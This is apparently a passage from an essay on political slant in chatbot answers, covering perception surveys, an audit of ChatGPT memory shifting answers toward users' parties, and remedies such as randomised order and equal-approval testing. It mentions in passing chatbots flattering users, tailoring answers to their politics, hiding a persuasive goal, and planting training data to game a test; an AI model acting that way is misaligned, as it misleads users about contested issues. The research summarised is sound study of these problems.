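Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, instead had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest.

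The researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. According to Hall, people this time rated Grok as the furthest left, and Gemini was the only model they didn't see as noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which he gives results by party.

The hostile media effect can't easily explain these results, because it would lead Democrats to see fair answers as leaning right. But many of the answers openly took a side, so their slant is easier to notice than a balanced answer's. Harrison cites an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, which was that the death penalty should be abolished. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime.

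When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the new answers as less slanted. One neutral answer, from a Google model, gave strong arguments from both sides of the death penalty debate. The neutral answers also tended to use words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". Better coverage may have made the answers seem fairer, but cautious words might have the same effect even if an answer gave much weaker arguments for one side.

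Raters may also not notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. They may react to which side comes last, but they can't tell from one answer whether the model always uses that order.

Hall accepts that readers' perceptions can conflict with the facts and that accuracy sometimes matters more than neutrality. He also considers large surveys like this one too expensive to run regularly.

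### Answers in people's own accounts

Most evaluations use standard questions that researchers send directly to a model, without any earlier conversations. Real users may get different answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that chatbots personalise their answers and change frequently.

In an MIT study of 16 million answers about elections, models changed their responses to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic" (Fortune, 2025). But people don't usually introduce themselves this way, and ChatGPT can draw on previous conversations even if a user never asked it to remember anything.

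In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton tested the effect of this memory just before the 2026 midterm elections. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants told the researchers about their politics, but this wasn't passed on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then used each person's own account to ask about the candidates' positions and the effects of tariffs, and to request voting advice and local election news.

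The extension sent ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, so the researchers had to separate that variation from the effect of memory. For example, if two answers without memory differed in slant by an average of 0.6 points, and an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.7, memory would account for the extra 0.1 points.

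Two grader models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory. If a grader rated every answer half a point too far to the left, the error would shift the scores with and without memory equally, so it would cancel out in the comparison.

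On average, the slant of an answer with memory differed from that of an answer without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. That is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. The effect on slant was largest for questions about news.

These averages include some much larger changes. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked for voting advice and got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. An Ohio Republican who cared most about drug prices got answers rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Both answers moved towards the user's party, which made the first more slanted and the second less slanted.

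The graders found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Algorithms+Elections Project attributes the slant mainly to what the answers emphasised, because their sources and tone did not differ substantially. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since two answers with the same sources and tone can still take different facts from those sources, which would be a difference in selection.

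The audit measures the effect of memory, so it can't show whether ChatGPT's answers were fair to begin with. If every answer leaned equally to the left with memory on and off, the estimated effect would be zero. Memory moves Democrats' answers left and Republicans' answers right. Those shifts could partly cancel out across the electorate while giving each side more of what it already believes.

Even with memory switched off, the model can often still see the user's name and approximate location, so the full effect of personalisation may be larger than the audit suggests. But the 160 people who agreed to install a browser extension may not be typical ChatGPT users.

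The researchers call their results preliminary and say the numbers may change as they refine their methods. They measured the text of answers, not whether anyone voted differently, and a shift of about 0.1 points on a grader's scale can't be converted into votes.

### Which choices each method can detect

The entries in this table follow from how each method works. "Indirectly" means that a choice could affect the result, but the result wouldn't show that the choice was the cause.

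| Method | Selection | Order | Emphasis | Argument strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bias score | Yes, if the grader notices what is missing, but not the choice of web sources | No | Yes, as asymmetric coverage | Indirectly |
| Anthropic's Paired Prompts | Only differences between the two answers in a pair | No | Only differences between the two answers | Only differences between the two answers |
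| Public ratings by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Indirectly, if raters know what is missing | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
| Princeton audit of ChatGPT's memory | Changes in the sources cited | Changes in which candidate comes first | Changes in length and tone, and other changes indirectly | Indirectly |

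## What could reduce the influence that the rules leave?

Order, which neither company's bias test checks, is the easiest of the four choices to fix, because a developer can leave it to chance.

### Tossing a coin for the order

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, and presenting a side first raises its support by two percentage points. For example, 51% of readers might support the increase if the case for it comes first, and 49% if it comes last.

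| How the chatbot orders the two cases | Readers who support the tax |
|---|---|
| Case for the tax always first | 510,000 |
| Case against the tax always first | 490,000 |
| Coin toss for each reader | About 500,000 |

Total support differs by 20,000 people between the two fixed orders, and tossing a coin for each reader puts it about midway. The number of readers who get each order will typically be within about 500 of half a million, which changes total support by only about 10 people.

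Randomising the order protects the overall result of a vote much better than it protects any one voter, because each reader still sees only one order. At least 20,000 of the million readers would support the tax after reading one version but not after reading the other, and a coin flip determines which version they see.

The chatbot has to choose the order of views at random for each answer, since a single random choice for the whole topic would push everyone the same way. Ordinary software should make that choice, because language models are poor at choosing at random. With three views, rotating through three orders can give each view an equal share of first and last places.

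Randomising which side comes first takes little effort, but the model has to write each answer in the chosen order rather than swap finished paragraphs, because the second may rebut the first. Readers who compare answers may also wonder why they differ. Randomising would, however, let the developer learn how much order matters by surveying some readers afterwards.

A chatbot could also alternate between the sides one point at a time, as Epstein and colleagues did with search results, although one side would still go first. Neither method changes which arguments the chatbot selects, how much it emphasizes them or how strong they are.

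### Asking the people an answer describes

Randomizing the order of the views doesn't help opponents of the tax if the paragraph about their view is a caricature. One way to check for that is the *ideological Turing test*, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed on the website Econlib (2011). A person passes by explaining an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its supporters do.

Caplan was responding to Paul Krugman, a liberal economist who had said that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives couldn't explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. Caplan added that a fair contest should compare people in the same field, because an economist's failure to explain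 a philosopher's theory proves little.

A developer could mix a chatbot's paragraph against the tax with five paragraphs by real opponents, then ask other opponents to pick out the chatbot's. If they succeed about one time in six, they are doing no better than guessing. But they might recognise the chatbot's style rather than a mistake about their views, so it may be better to ask them whether its paragraph accurately describes what they think.

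This test can reveal missing arguments, loaded wording and weak reasoning within each case. It doesn't cover order or relative length, so one side's paragraph could pass even if it got only a quarter of the space. Passing also doesn't guarantee that an answer contains the best arguments, since many people defend their views badly. Caplan's post describes a method but reports no results.

### Equal approval

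Stray proposes showing the whole answer to people on every side. They would say whether it represents their view fairly alongside the others, not whether it is the answer they wanted. The developer would then pick the answer with the highest approval among those that all sides approve of equally, which Stray calls *maximum equal approval*.

Suppose a developer tests four answers about the tax and scores approval from 0 to 1:

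| Answer | Approval from supporters | Approval from opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

C has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer B, so the developer should reject C. The other three are on the *Pareto frontier*, which means no other answer pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. B has the smallest gap of those three, so the developer should choose B.

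Stray and colleagues tested the idea with 7,434 Americans. They compared GPT-5.4's balanced answers with one-sided answers and with five models' default answers. The balanced answer won on 12 of the 20 issues, and the runner-up won on 3. On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued for their own side. The gap was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues think these people objected to the answer including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

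Missing arguments, unequal space and weak reasoning can all affect approval, but approval doesn't show which of them caused a problem. Developers also can't use it to learn about undecided readers, who may be the easiest to influence, because everyone in the study had to pick a side.

### What approval can reward

A model trained to maximise approval may learn to flatter. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users tended to prefer flattering AI to systems that challenged them. A chatbot that knows a user's politics can earn her approval by favouring her views.

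This is harder when both sides see the same answer, since it can't match everyone's views. But the answer could include praise for both sides' good intentions and omit the most uncomfortable objection to each. If this version scored 0.75 with both sides, it would beat answer B while giving readers less information.

Bland answers could win in a similar way. Stray expects that better arguments for one side will usually make the other side less happy with an answer. Weakening the arguments for both sides might therefore gain more approval from opponents than it loses from supporters. Participants who strongly disliked an answer often complained of boilerplate or oversimplification, which is some evidence against this, although readers can complain only about what they notice.

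The ratings also suggest that people find it hard to separate fairness from agreement. Participants rated answers that argued for their own side as about as fair as balanced ones, with an average difference of 2% or less. One side's fairness ratings are therefore nearly useless alone, so the test has to combine ratings from both sides. The main results come from responses to the statement "I approve of this AI response", rather than the question Stray originally proposed. Several differently worded questions gave similar results, perhaps because people answered all of them according to how much they liked the response.

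Stray also warns that someone could game the test by making a fringe position seem popular, for example by planting text in a model's training data.

### Warnings about slant

Developers could also warn readers that an answer may favor one side. Researchers have tested warnings for persuasive chatbots, flattering chatbots and biased writing assistants, but apparently not for balanced answers.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots that tried to change their opinions. Some people first read a short warning that models can present information selectively and emphasise one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, without significantly reducing trust in generative AI. That percentage depends on how one combines their two experiments. On a 100-point scale, the reduction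 was 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4 points that unwarned people moved on average.

A notice has to tell people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with an "AI-generated" label. The label didn't reduce the shift, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

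Two other trials found that warnings gave no clear protection. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it less, but didn't make them significantly less sure they were in the right or more willing to make amends. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warnings shown before or after writing didn't reduce the influence of slanted suggestions.

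Warnings may work best when people can see an argument and argue back. They may do less when the influence comes from feeling understood, or from wording people have already adopted as their own. A balanced answer contains visible arguments, but its lean is hard to see. Someone talking to a persuasive chatbot soon knows which way it is pushing, but a reader warned only that a balanced answer might favour one side doesn't know which side. The hostile media effect suggests that she will suspect it of favouring her opponents.

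Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warning cut persuasion by 28%, and the share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%.

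A more useful notice would describe a specific habit, such as "This assistant usually ends with the case against." But a developer who has measured the habit could usually correct it instead. Models can't be relied on to find such habits themselves. Fisher and colleagues use the term *output transparency* for a model openly stating the slant of its answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro did this in 93% of its answers to political questions when the prompt had assigned it a viewpoint, and in none when the prompt hadn't.

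### Letting readers ask for more

An answer can also list what it omits. OpenAI's sample reply on taxing the wealthy could end: "For brevity, I omitted arguments about property rights and the political power of the very rich. I can add either." These 20 words would make the reply about 15% longer.

The chatbot could also offer a button that shows the views in the other order or adds another view. Links to advocates' own writing would let readers see the arguments without relying on the model's summary. Together, these options could compensate for poor selection, an unhelpful order or weak arguments, but only for people who use them.

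The model also selects which omissions to list, and it may miss the most important one. A half-sentence about an objection could also make readers more resistant to the full version.

No published trials appear to have tested these controls in balanced answers. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a related experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. It tested an AI voter guide that drew its information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan source. Participants who used the guide rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with those who used their preferred sources, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who more closely matched their policy preferences.

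A guide can therefore influence people even when they consider it unbiased, and many would welcome these particular effects. Because the experiment compared the whole guide with other sources, it can't show how much using Ballotpedia contributed.

### Comparing chatbots with human deliberation

A developer could instead measure how answers change people's opinions, but this requires a standard for telling good changes from bad ones. Luke Hewitt, Maximilian Kroner Dale and Paul de Font-Reaulx propose one in *DeliberationBench*, which compares the effects of chatbots with those of *deliberative polls*.

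In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the survey again. The researchers used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total and covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots.

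The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of them discussed one of 12 groups of proposals with their assigned model, which acted as a discussion partner and had no instructions to persuade. The rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the relevant proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

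For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after a chatbot conversation with the average change in the deliberative poll. Suppose deliberation raised support for one proposal by 1 point and lowered support for another by 0.5. A chatbot that raised the first by 0.4 and lowered the second by 0.2 would show the same pattern with smaller effects.

Across the real proposals, the two sets of changes were positively correlated, both on general political issues (*p* = 0.02) and on AI policy (*p* = 0.01). The correlation was not significant for people who had talked about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

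The chatbots didn't reproduce every effect of deliberation. Deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions by 0.31 points, but the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than people with opposing views would, though they didn't test this.

They give several reasons for using deliberation as the standard. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that hearing from opponents and experts is a fair way to form an opinion, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinions should move. Participants also learn about the subject, and those who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they accept.

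But someone still has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials, which brings back the problem of selection. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the method reflects Western liberal ideas and that their data come only from the United States. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. Because a chatbot might inform people better than a poll did, the researchers recommend investigating large differences case by case and advise against training models to match the polls.

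Steering can also leave the correlation unchanged, as it would if a model moved people an extra half point towards agreement on every proposal. A match could also arise for the wrong reason. If deliberation made people more favourable to renewable energy, a chatbot that always favoured renewable energy would match that result even if its arguments were poor.

The researchers found few differences between models, but each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, far too few to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment tested whole conversations, so it can't separate the effects of selection, order, emphasis and argument strength. A developer could isolate the effect of order by giving different readers the same balanced answer in two orders and comparing each result with a deliberative poll.

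### Short answers and disputed facts

Many of these remedies make answers longer. Stray and colleagues point out that long answers are harder to read and that adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval.

One proposed rule for choosing which views to include is that, if an answer has room for *k* positions, any group that shares a view and makes up at least 1/*k* of the population should have a place. In the hypothetical city where opinion on car-free streets split 50%, 30% and 20%, an answer with three places would guarantee a place only to the largest group, because the other two are each smaller than a third. Guaranteeing a place to all three groups would take five places, which may be too many for a short reply.

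Treating both sides alike can also mislead readers about facts. If a chatbot randomised the order of an answer on whether vaccines cause autism, half of its readers would read the false claim last. A convincing account of that claim could pass an ideological Turing test, and equal approval would require satisfying the people who believe it. Stray and colleagues tested only questions that depend on values. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this.

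On questions that involve both facts and values, such as rent caps, a model could start with the evidence and randomise only the order of the arguments about values.
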